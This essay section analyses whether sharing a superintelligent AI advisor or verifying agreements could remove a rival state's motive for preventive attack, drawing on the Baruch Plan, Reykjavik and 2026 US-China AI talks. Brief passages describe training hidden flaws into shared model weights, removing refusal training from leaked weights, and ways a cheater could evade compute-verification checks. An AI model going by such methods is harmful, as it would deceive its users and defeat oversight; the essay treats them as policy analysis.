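Resilience affects the motives for attack differently at each stage. Before the advisor exists, dispersed data centres make a preventive strike less likely to work, but they don't improve what the rival can expect from peace. In the worked example, the rival's share still falls to a tenth. If the rival adopted the same strategy and became confident that it could withstand the holder's new weapons, its expected share would rise, and above a third it would prefer peace. After the advisor arrives, similar confidence would give the holder less reason to bomb the rival's project.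 In a crisis, each side could wait longer before deciding whether an attack was coming.

The strategy may therefore work best if both states follow it. But some defences could look like preparations for an attack. If the holder buries its data centres, builds missile defences and practises fighting AI-enabled forces, the rival may suspect that the holder wants to strike first and survive the retaliation. Spare power supplies and secure backups would arouse less suspicion than missile defences. A mutual promise not to attack AI projects, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes, might ease some of that suspicion.

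## Whether sharing the advisor could remove the incentive to attack

Spare data centres and threats of retaliation make an attack less attractive, but they leave the rival with the same poor prospects if it stays at peace. Sharing the advisor would improve those prospects. In the worked example, sharing would have to raise the rival's expected share of the stake from a tenth to more than a third to remove the incentive to attack.

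The holder could offer the rival a share of the advisor's profits, permission to ask it questions, a copy of the weights, or joint ownership. To remove the incentive to attack, the offer must reduce the shift in power, and the holder must be unable to withdraw it after growing stronger. The rival also has to trust the answers it gets, and the holder has to gain enough to agree. Nobody has tried any of these offers with a superintelligent advisor, so the ratings below are judgements.

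| Offer | Reduces the shift in power | Hard to withdraw | Rival can trust the answers | Holder gains enough to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | Slightly | No | Gets no answers | Probably |
| Access to ask questions | While it lasts | No | Only those it can check | Probably |
| Copy of the weights | Largely, if the rival has chips | Yes, but the copy goes out of date | Mostly | Doubtful |
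| Joint ownership | Largely | Only if neither side can seize the system | Mostly | Doubtful |

### Money, answers, weights and ownership

Paying the rival could remove its incentive to attack if it mainly fears getting bad bargains. To raise the rival's total from a tenth of the stake to a third, the holder would have to pay it something worth about 0.23 of the stake each year. The holder might easily afford that if the advisor had made it much richer.

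Paying the rival a share of the gains works much less well if the rival fears domination. Suppose the rival sees a 5% chance that the holder will destroy it, and counts its destruction as a loss of 100. The holder would then have to pay it about 0.79 of the stake each year to make peace as good as attack. The holder could also stop paying at any time, and a government that fears invasion can use the payments to defend itself only if it has time to turn them into weapons. Tan's finding that a share of the prize can stop states from deploying unsafe AI too early therefore does not mean that a similar share would prevent a war.

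Letting the rival question the advisor would give it some of the advisor's power. The rival's engineers could ask how to counter the holder's new missiles, and its diplomats could prepare as well as the holder's. The weights would stay in one place, which limits theft and misuse, and the holder could charge for the service. But the holder could cut off access, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when the rival needs it most. The rival should ask its most important questions first, since it would keep the answers. As with a stolen copy, access would have to preserve parity for more than five of the nine remaining years to make peace the better choice.

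The holder could also leave the account open and secretly make the answers worse. If it spoiled one answer in a hundred at random, a rival that checked 300 answers would have about a 95% chance of finding a bad one. A careful holder would instead spoil the answers that are hardest to check, such as a forecast of how its own president will react to a blockade. The rival could ask the same question through a friendly country's account and compare the replies, but this only helps if the holder doesn't recognise the question. The holder may also read everything the rival asks.

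Giving the rival a copy of the weights solves most of these problems. The rival can run the model in private and test it for as long as it likes, and the holder can't take it back. But the holder could still have trained a hidden flaw into the model or kept a better one for itself. As with a stolen copy, the rival would also need enough chips and regular updates.

Giving away the weights would create the same dangers of misuse as having them stolen. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

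The holder may see little reason to share the weights. If sharing preserves an equal split, the holder gets 5 over ten years, the same as if it had never built the advisor. That is still more than the 4 it would get from a war, and it would also have the advisor's civil benefits. A holder that mainly wants new medicines could accept this, but one that wants to win the dispute probably wouldn't.

Under joint ownership, neither government could use the advisor for military purposes without the other's consent. This could almost eliminate the shift in power, because neither side would get secret military advice. But each would have to show the other its questions, and whichever country housed the computers could seize them. Either side might also build a second advisor in secret.

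### The price of distrust

In the earlier calculation, a rival promised half the stake had to think the holder more than about 58% likely to keep its word to prefer peace. A holder that the rival trusts more can promise less. Let s be the promised share and k the chance that the holder keeps its word. The rival is indifferent between attack and peace when ks + 0.1(1 − k) = 1/3, assuming the holder also concedes the whole stake in the first year. The table shows the share the holder must promise and what it receives over ten years if it keeps its word.

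| Rival's estimate that the promise will be kept | Yearly share the holder must promise | Holder's ten-year total if it keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 5.5 |
| 68% | 0.44 | 5.0 |
| 58% | 0.50 | 4.5 |

An honest holder can get 5 by not building the advisor and splitting the stake equally. If the rival's confidence is below about 68%, this is the better choice for the honest holder, unless the advisor's civil benefits make up the difference. A holder that plans to cheat expects 0.9 of the stake in each of the nine later years, or 8.1 in total, whatever it promises. It would therefore accept terms that an honest holder would refuse, so an unusually generous offer could be a reason for suspicion.

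Patell and Guest find a similar problem with sunk costs, which a state pays upfront to show good faith and cannot recover. A state that plans to dominate others has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained state does, because it expects to exploit its advantage later. It would therefore be willing to pay the same costs, so a rival could not tell the two apart by their spending.

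### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report's plan relied on transparency and cooperative security measures rather than immediate punishment, and needed Soviet cooperation to work. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June, added punishments that no great power could veto.

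Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry, so the plan is a fairly close precedent for joint ownership of an advisor. The difficulty was the order of the steps. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch's terms. The nations would first agree on a system of control, put it into effect and set up punishments for violations. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce them.

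A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse, an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks (described in a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith 1946). Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building any.

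The United Nations' atomic energy commission endorsed the main American proposals in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the United States and the Soviet Union never reached an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

This history shows that an offer may do little to reassure a rival if the holder keeps its advantage until the last step, but it does not show that a different order would have succeeded. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. They may have wanted their own bomb whatever the Americans offered. The plan's failure also did not lead to an attack. The Soviet Union raced and spied instead, and it had little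 ability to bomb American atomic plants.

The plan did have many supporters. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied the period for lessons about other powerful technologies and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But those who support a scheme in general can still disagree about who must give something up first.

An advisor might make that easier, because the holder can give away a copy and keep the original. The holder could deliver the weights on the day it starts using them, and neither side would have to disarm first. The rival would still have to believe it had received the best version.

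### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Forty years later, another American president, Ronald Reagan, offered to share the technology from his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suggested that the United States might strike first and use the shield to block Soviet retaliation. A rival might fear an advisor for much the same reason.

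The two men met at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for their first afternoon, Reagan offered to sign a treaty that committed the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also said that in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to put them under international control. Gorbachev went on to his next question without responding.

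At the end of the session, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share seriously. The United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", he said. Sharing its high technology would be "a second American Revolution", and he said that would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

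Gorbachev judged a U.S. promise about the future by how the United States was acting at the time. A holder that restricts its rival's access to advanced chips would probably face the same objection if it promised to share its advisor. It could make a later promise more believable by sharing something useful now, even if only answers to medical questions.

Reagan tried again the next morning. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that the United States would share the results of its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. Gorbachev instead asked both sides to promise not to withdraw for ten years from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and to keep SDI research in the laboratory. He said that once the two sides began to reduce their weapons, neither should be able to act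 behind the other's back. In effect, he preferred to limit the shift in power rather than rely on American generosity afterwards.

*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) recounts that a Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". Reagan's offer seems sincere to Savranskaya and Blanton, who ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it. Reagan would then have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fierce opposition from the American military and foreign policy establishment, though with strong public support for the wider agreement.

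A government's intentions can change quickly. By 30 October, Savranskaya and Blanton write, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's position on SDI research, but the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove his national security adviser, whose replacement had little interest in abolishing nuclear weapons. A presidential directive of 3 November had already left out that Reagan and his secretary of state had told Gorbachev they would welcome abolition. A rival that accepts a president's promise therefore has to consider whether the president's officials will carry it out, and who will replace them.

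The failure of Reagan's offer to share SDI at Reykjavik does not prove that sharing fails when a rival is afraid. Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, and his scientists had advised him that decoys and extra warheads could counter it cheaply. He could therefore refuse the offer without expecting disaster. There was also no working shield to share, so the promise depended on research that might fail. A rival that expected the advisor to exist next year might study the terms more carefully, but it would also lose more if the holder broke its word.

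### Promises and proposals for AI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that this would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's promise could slow a race between firms, because a leader that expected help from its closest competitor would have less reason to skip tests. But the promise commits a trailing firm to help the leader, while a rival state that is behind needs help from the leader. If two American laboratories combined their staff and chips, the Chinese government might find the American lead even more threatening. OpenAI also decides which projects qualify. There is no public sign that it has ever used the clause, and it is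 unclear whether it would honour it today.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company may find this easy to accept because it pays nothing unless it makes such profits. The commitment could make a firm's success less alarming to people who would otherwise get nothing. But it would not give a foreign government any military advice, and the company's own government could block payments to an enemy.

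No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause as a binding commitment. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised anything beyond the cap to its nonprofit parent. In its 2025 restructuring, the company replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of them. The nonprofit may benefit from the exchange, but the original commitment lasted only six years and ended before any windfall arrived.

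In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests letting people worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, under rules the host government sets. Foreign investors, perhaps including governments, could then profit from a system their own country had not built. No company or state has committed to this proposal.

Share ownership would give a rival something to lose by bombing the holder's data centres. In the worked example, shares that paid the rival a tenth of the stake each year would raise the value of peace from 1.9 to 2.8, but attacking would still be worth 4. The shares would have to pay more than twice as much to make peace the better choice. The holder's government could also freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and other states will remember that before they rely on assets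 abroad. A minority shareholder also can't make the company give it military advice, and it can't stop the host government from nationalising the company. Open investment may therefore reduce resentment over money more than it reduces fear of domination.

### What could make sharing harder to undo

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller recommends making rewards depend on good behaviour. This gives the holder some influence over the rival, but it also leaves the rival afraid that the holder will invent an excuse to stop the rewards. The most promising arrangements seem to be those that limit what the holder can take back, or what it gains by trying to take it back.

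Sharing the advisor in stages could remove the incentive to attack, but only if progress is gradual. Suppose the advisor arrives in four versions, each of which would lower the rival's yearly share by 0.1 if the holder kept it to itself. The holder delivers each version before it starts using the next, and the rival accepts some limit on its own project in return. If the holder withholds one version, the rival's share falls from 0.5 to 0.4, still above the third it needs to prefer peace, so it can wait to see whether the delivery comes. If one version alone would lower the rival's share by 0.3, withholding it would leave the rival with 0.2 and restore the incentive to attack first.

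The holder could also hand over something valuable that it would lose by breaking its promise. Breaking the promise as soon as the advisor arrives would raise the holder's share from 0.5 to 0.9 for nine years, a gain of 3.6. In Patell and Guest's formal model, such a penalty restrains an aggressive state only if it is at least as large as the state's gain from exploiting its advantage. The asset would therefore have to be worth at least 3.6, more than a third of the whole stake over ten years. Its required value could fall by 0.4 a year, since the holder would gain less by breaking the promise later.

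Money would be a poor hostage if AI made its holder much richer. Patell and Guest suggest placing treasured historical artefacts with a third party instead, since AI would not make them more abundant. They find computing power more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

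The holder might try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the holder would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. If the host could use the seized chips itself, it might also falsely accuse the holder to get them. Letting the host destroy the chips but not run them would remove most of that temptation.

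The holder could use a similar arrangement to make the rival's ability to question the advisor harder to withdraw. It could store an encrypted copy of the weights on the rival's soil and give the key to a neutral state, which would release it if the holder closed the account. The rival could not misuse the weights before then. Suppose a successful release would restore half the stake to the rival, and a failed one would leave it with a tenth. Even a rival certain of being cut off would then prefer peace if the release were more than about 58% likely to work. The neutral state would have to resist pressure from both sides, the rival would need its own chips, and the holder would have to keep the copy up to date.

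AI itself might help the holder commit. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that tell AI systems how to behave. An advisor trained on such a specification would refuse to help its holder overthrow a foreign government. Even if this worked, the holder could still cheat, but without help from its most capable advisor.

Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably, and Patell and Guest describe two further gaps. An advisor might help build a successor without the restriction, and a harmless answer about materials or engines could still be used to make a weapon. Making the restriction permanent in every later version would also be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a badly chosen rule.

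The holder could instead put the limits into the weapons that the advisor helps to design. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A rival would have less to fear from a new missile that could never strike first. But the weapon must be able to recognise an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace only has to determine its own location, which is simpler. Such limits would reassure the rival only if they covered most of the holder's arsenal, including the weapons it had before the advisor arrived.

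## Whether verification could make restraint or sharing believable

A missile that disables itself in foreign airspace reassures a rival only if the rival can check that the mechanism is there. The same is true of the holder's other promises about its advisor. Verification, which lets one side check that another is keeping an agreement, could replace some of the trust that the two governments lack.

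Verification can't make a state want an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a race to superintelligence, some pairs of states would prefer a mutual pause and race only because each fears that the other would exploit its restraint. Inspectors could help those states. Other pairs race because each state fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe, and inspectors would only confirm that both were racing. Roussel and colleagues add that even a moratorium in both states' interest might fail if nobody could verify it.

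### Four promises and the traces they leave

The holder could promise not to train the advisor, not to run it beyond some limit, or not to ask it forbidden questions. It could also promise to give its partner the same system it uses itself. Some of these promises take far more equipment to break than others.

| Promise | What it takes to break it | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train the advisor | Thousands of advanced chips for months | Large |
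| Not to run it beyond a limit | Spare chips in a data centre | Moderate, and smaller for light use |
| Not to ask it forbidden questions | A few minutes on a permitted machine | Almost none |
| To give the partner the same system | A better or altered version that the holder keeps back | Almost none, unless the holder trains a new model |

Training is the easiest to check. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) design checks for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Such projects can cost billions of dollars, and they employ many people who might reveal them.

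Once the advisor exists, a limit on running it is harder to enforce. An advisor serving only a general staff could run on much less hardware than a service for millions of customers. Baker and colleagues doubt that power meters and similar sensors would reveal small deployments, which could fall within the instruments' margin of error. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its meters are accurate to 2%, for example, a state could use 2,000 chips for forbidden work without producing a suspicious reading.

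Answering forbidden questions takes hardly any computing. At the price RAND estimated in 2024 for running a model, 10,000 answers of 10,000 word fragments each would cost less than $500. Even if a superintelligent advisor cost a thousand times as much to run, those answers would cost less than 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

Random checks would probably miss a small number of violations. Suppose the advisor gives a million answers and inspectors examine one in every thousand. If a tenth of the answers break the rules, the inspectors will almost certainly find some. If only ten do, they have about a 1% chance of finding any, though a single answer could describe a flaw in the rival's air defences. The inspectors would also have to decide which questions are military, although some, such as questions about heat-resistant alloys, have both civilian and military uses.

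A promise to share the same system involves two claims, which Baker and colleagues treat as separate rules. One is that the partner's answers come from the model the holder named, in response to the question the partner asked. A reliable check of this would stop the holder from secretly substituting a weaker model, but it would not reveal a flaw the holder had trained into the model, such as a tendency to give worse forecasts to anyone who writes in Chinese.

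The other claim is that the holder has no better model. To confirm this, inspectors would have to search every computer where the holder might keep one. Training a large new model would leave traces, but the holder might instead improve its own copy with a little extra training on weapons data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

### What inspection gives away

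A more thorough inspection would catch more violations, but if it reveals enough to assure one side, it may also reveal enough to harm the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined this conflict between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Vaynman and Volpe cite in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

For example, suppose ending an AI race would save the holder 0.05 of the stake each year, but inspections thorough enough to convince the rival would expose weaknesses in the holder's defences and reduce its share by 0.08 a year. The holder would refuse those inspections. It might accept lighter ones that reduced its share by only 0.03, but these would not convince the rival. Both sides could therefore want an agreement but find no inspections they would both accept.

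Nuclear inspections largely avoided this problem. According to Vaynman and Volpe, states accepted them because atomic energy was a narrow field with its own buildings. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit a power plant and learn very little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Warships and military aircraft are a different case but equally manageable, because outsiders can usually tell them from civilian ships and planes.

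AI has neither advantage, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in the "dead zone" for arms control and consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They expect effective checks on the leading models to require states to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. In their view, the harm from this openness would always outweigh the benefits of restraint.

### A cartel of states and firms

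Vaynman and Volpe propose making AI's military uses easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. They see an encouraging precedent in the history of rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the space launchers remained above ground and used liquid fuel. Outsiders could then tell them apart, although neither government had made these choices for the sake of arms control.

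Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading AI states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might put cryptographic marks in military AI systems, run them on distinct hardware and isolated networks, and submit them to regular audits. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to obtain advanced military AI from members. They model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinated their nuclear exports and imposed stricter rules on other countries. India could not buy sensitive technology from them until it won an exemption in 2008.

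Private companies lead AI development, so they would have to join any agreement too. Vaynman and Volpe expect them to join mainly for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are also major customers for AI and could refuse to buy from firms that did not join.

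The cartel would help more with AI inside weapons than with an advisor. A mark in a missile's guidance software shows that the missile uses military AI, but a missile designed with a civilian advisor's help need not carry one. A defence ministry could keep its own advisor on separate hardware, as the rules required, and still have an engineer ask a civilian advisor its most sensitive questions.

Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel also requires that no state can keep a secret lead for long and that cheating brings only a limited advantage. If cheating could bring a large advantage quickly, no state would risk an agreement. They expect no major power to lead by much, which would satisfy both conditions. But a rival that expects its share to fall from half the stake to a tenth has rejected that assumption. The cartel would therefore be most feasible between governments that have little reason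 to attack each other's projects anyway.

### Checking computers without reading their secrets

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting AI directly, because they think machines could examine sensitive material and report to inspectors only whether the other side had kept the rules. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Their paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, divides verification into four tasks.

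Inspectors first have to establish that there are no hidden data centres and no large collections of chips spread over many smaller sites. Each known data centre then declares the work it has done, which must add up to what its chips could have done. Next, the inspectors check that the declared models and answers came from the code and data the developer named. Finally, they test the models against the agreed rules, for example by measuring how much a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

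A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If three of them would catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, it faces a 20% risk of being caught. It could also commit small violations that each escape a different check but together amount to a serious breach.

A check that preserves secrets might start with a developer declaring that its data centre spent March training a medical model. A device that both governments have examined would record the data passing between the chips. The governments would maintain a small cluster of computers that each could protect from tampering by the other. This cluster would repeat a randomly chosen part of the declared work and compare the results with the recording. The inspectors would learn whether they match without seeing the model's weights or the developer's methods.

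Each step has unsolved engineering problems. Running the same model on the same input can produce slightly different calculations, so an honest declaration may not match a repeat of the calculation. A cheater could write code designed to pass a check that repeats only part of the work. Either government might also hide a flaw in the monitoring equipment and use it to falsify results or steal weights. Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every problem they identify, but many of the necessary devices did not exist when they wrote.

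| Method | What it would show | State of development in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence | Violations that people know about or spies can discover | In use in other fields, with uncertain effectiveness for AI |
| Security features inside chips | What code and data a chip has used | Some features are common in products, but not yet secure enough for this purpose |
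| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Mostly a design, though some existing devices might be suitable |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial repeats | Whether a data centre did more work than it declared | Simple sensors exist, but the full system is a design |

Baker and colleagues count these as six methods, because they count the three that rely on people separately. Satellite images would be a supplement. The features inside chips come closest to a prototype and could eventually provide the most precise evidence, but states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Engineers could add some versions of the taps and sensors to existing data centres.

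The methods that rely on people could begin soonest, but they work best when many people must keep the secret, as in a large training project. If only 30 loyal officials have access to an advisor, inspectors may never find one willing to report a forbidden question. Baker and colleagues think the chip features and taps might reveal even small-scale use, since they could show everything a chip does. But the closer the monitoring comes to individual questions, the more it matters that no foreign official can read them.

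For now, the evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism, because the technology that could overcome the problems they describe is not ready. If it works, it would ease the conflict between inspection and commercial secrecy, at least for large training projects, but it would not show whether an answer about alloys was meant for a turbine or a missile.

### Catching a violation in time

Discovering a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. Suppose two governments agree not to train an advisor, and inspectors have a 15% chance each month of discovering a secret project. After a discovery, the other government needs three months to respond, perhaps by restarting its own project or persuading other countries to cut off the violator's supply of chips.

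If the project takes 12 months, the inspectors must discover it in the first nine. The chance that they miss it in all nine is 0.85⁹, or about 23%, so they have about a 77% chance of catching it in time. A six-month project leaves them only three months, and that chance falls to about 39%.

| Length of the secret project | 15% monthly chance of discovery, three months to respond | 30% monthly chance, three months to respond | 15% monthly chance, one month to respond |
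|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 77% | 96% | 83% |
| 6 months | 39% | 66% | 56% |
| 4 months | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Better inspections help most against long projects, while the benefit of a quicker response is greatest when projects are short. In the earlier illustration, a secret project was worth trying if the chance of detection was below about 78%. A 12-month project would therefore be only marginally attractive to a holder, but a six-month one would be worth about 6.8, compared with 5 for keeping the agreement.

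Even inspections that fail to deter cheating can reassure the rival. In the earlier example of a promise to share, the rival had to be about 58% confident that the holder would keep its word. Suppose that catching a violation in time lets the rival keep the half of the stake it was promised. With a 39% chance of catching a violation, the rival needs only about 32% confidence in the holder. With a 77% chance, it prefers peace even if it is certain that the holder will try to cheat. These figures optimistically assume that the response to a violation works without loss to the rival.

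Breakout is when a party leaves an agreement, or cheats on it, and rushes to get the capability it forbids. A state could break out openly by expelling the inspectors and putting its civilian data centres to work on an advisor. The rival would know at once, but it would still need three months to respond. An agreement that lets both sides keep very large data centres therefore gives the rival less time to respond than one that limits them. If the advisor already exists and the agreement only restricts its use, breakout takes as long as loading the weights onto more chips. Tan's model suggests that a state may also break out because it learns from monitoring that it is about to lose.

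If the monthly chance of discovery is proportional to the number of chips, a cheat would be safer training quickly on many chips than slowly on few. Halving the chips would lower that chance to 7.5% but stretch the 12-month project to 24 months, and inspectors would then have an 81% chance of catching it in time. Doubling the chips would raise the monthly chance to 30% but finish the work in six months, which lowers the chance of catching it in time to 66%. The faster project is safer for the cheat because the other side needs the same time to respond in either case, and that time takes up a larger share of a shorter project. A small cluster would be attractive mainly if it fell below the size that inspectors look for.

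Research progress weakens every agreement over time. If better methods keep halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a project that takes 12 months today would take six months on the same chips if started eight months from now. If started 16 months from now, it would take three months, too little time for anyone to discover it soon enough. Baker and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI development still needed more and more chips in 2025 despite such improvements. But developers were aiming at ever better systems, whereas an agreement would forbid a fixed level of ability, which takes less and less computing power to reach. The agreement's limits on computing would therefore have to tighten regularly.

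Chips that block forbidden work could stop some violations without waiting for governments to act. Baker and colleagues warn that such tools could also concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Otherwise, one side could use these controls to shut down the other's hospitals in a crisis.

False alarms create the opposite danger. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the holder is cheating, and the monitoring equipment raises a false alarm in 1% of the months in which the holder is innocent. After an alarm, the rival's suspicion should rise to about 44%. The holder is still probably innocent, but in the earlier example of a secret project, which started from an equal split, attacking became the better choice once suspicion passed about 28%. The two governments would need a quick way to ask for an explanation before either acted on the alarm.

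### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to build such a channel but have announced no inspections of each other's AI projects. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. After Xi and Trump met in May 2026, Beijing said they had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI.

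The first round was held in the United States that September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. A White House fact sheet then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If the channel is used only to report accidents, it would not help a rival that had detected a suspicious training run.

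On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This could be useful groundwork, because governments that measure a model's abilities differently will struggle to agree on whether it has crossed a limit. Comparing methods is much less intrusive, though, than letting the other side test a model. The two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

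Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was less specific. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so the two sides have no shared text to check each other's behaviour against.

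The agreement would barely affect the use of a superintelligent advisor, because people already make the decisions when they use one. A general who accepted every recommendation within ten seconds would arguably still be complying, and no satellite or power meter could show how long he had considered each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

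American chip policy may make verification harder. The Commerce Department's new restrictions of 16 November also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind (AsiaOne). If China succeeds, American sales records will be a poorer guide to how much computing power it has, and each side will have to trust security features in chips that the other designed. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the blanket bans.

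VOA reports that Trump also says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he accepts that the technology needs watching. A frightening incident might change his mind or a successor's. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick international cooperation, even between rivals. If governments wanted an agreement after a similar shock, they could use only verification methods that engineers had already built and tested. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend research funding, pilot programmes with willing companies, and trials in which experts try to defeat the equipment. A government could begin all of this without agreeing to limit its own AI.
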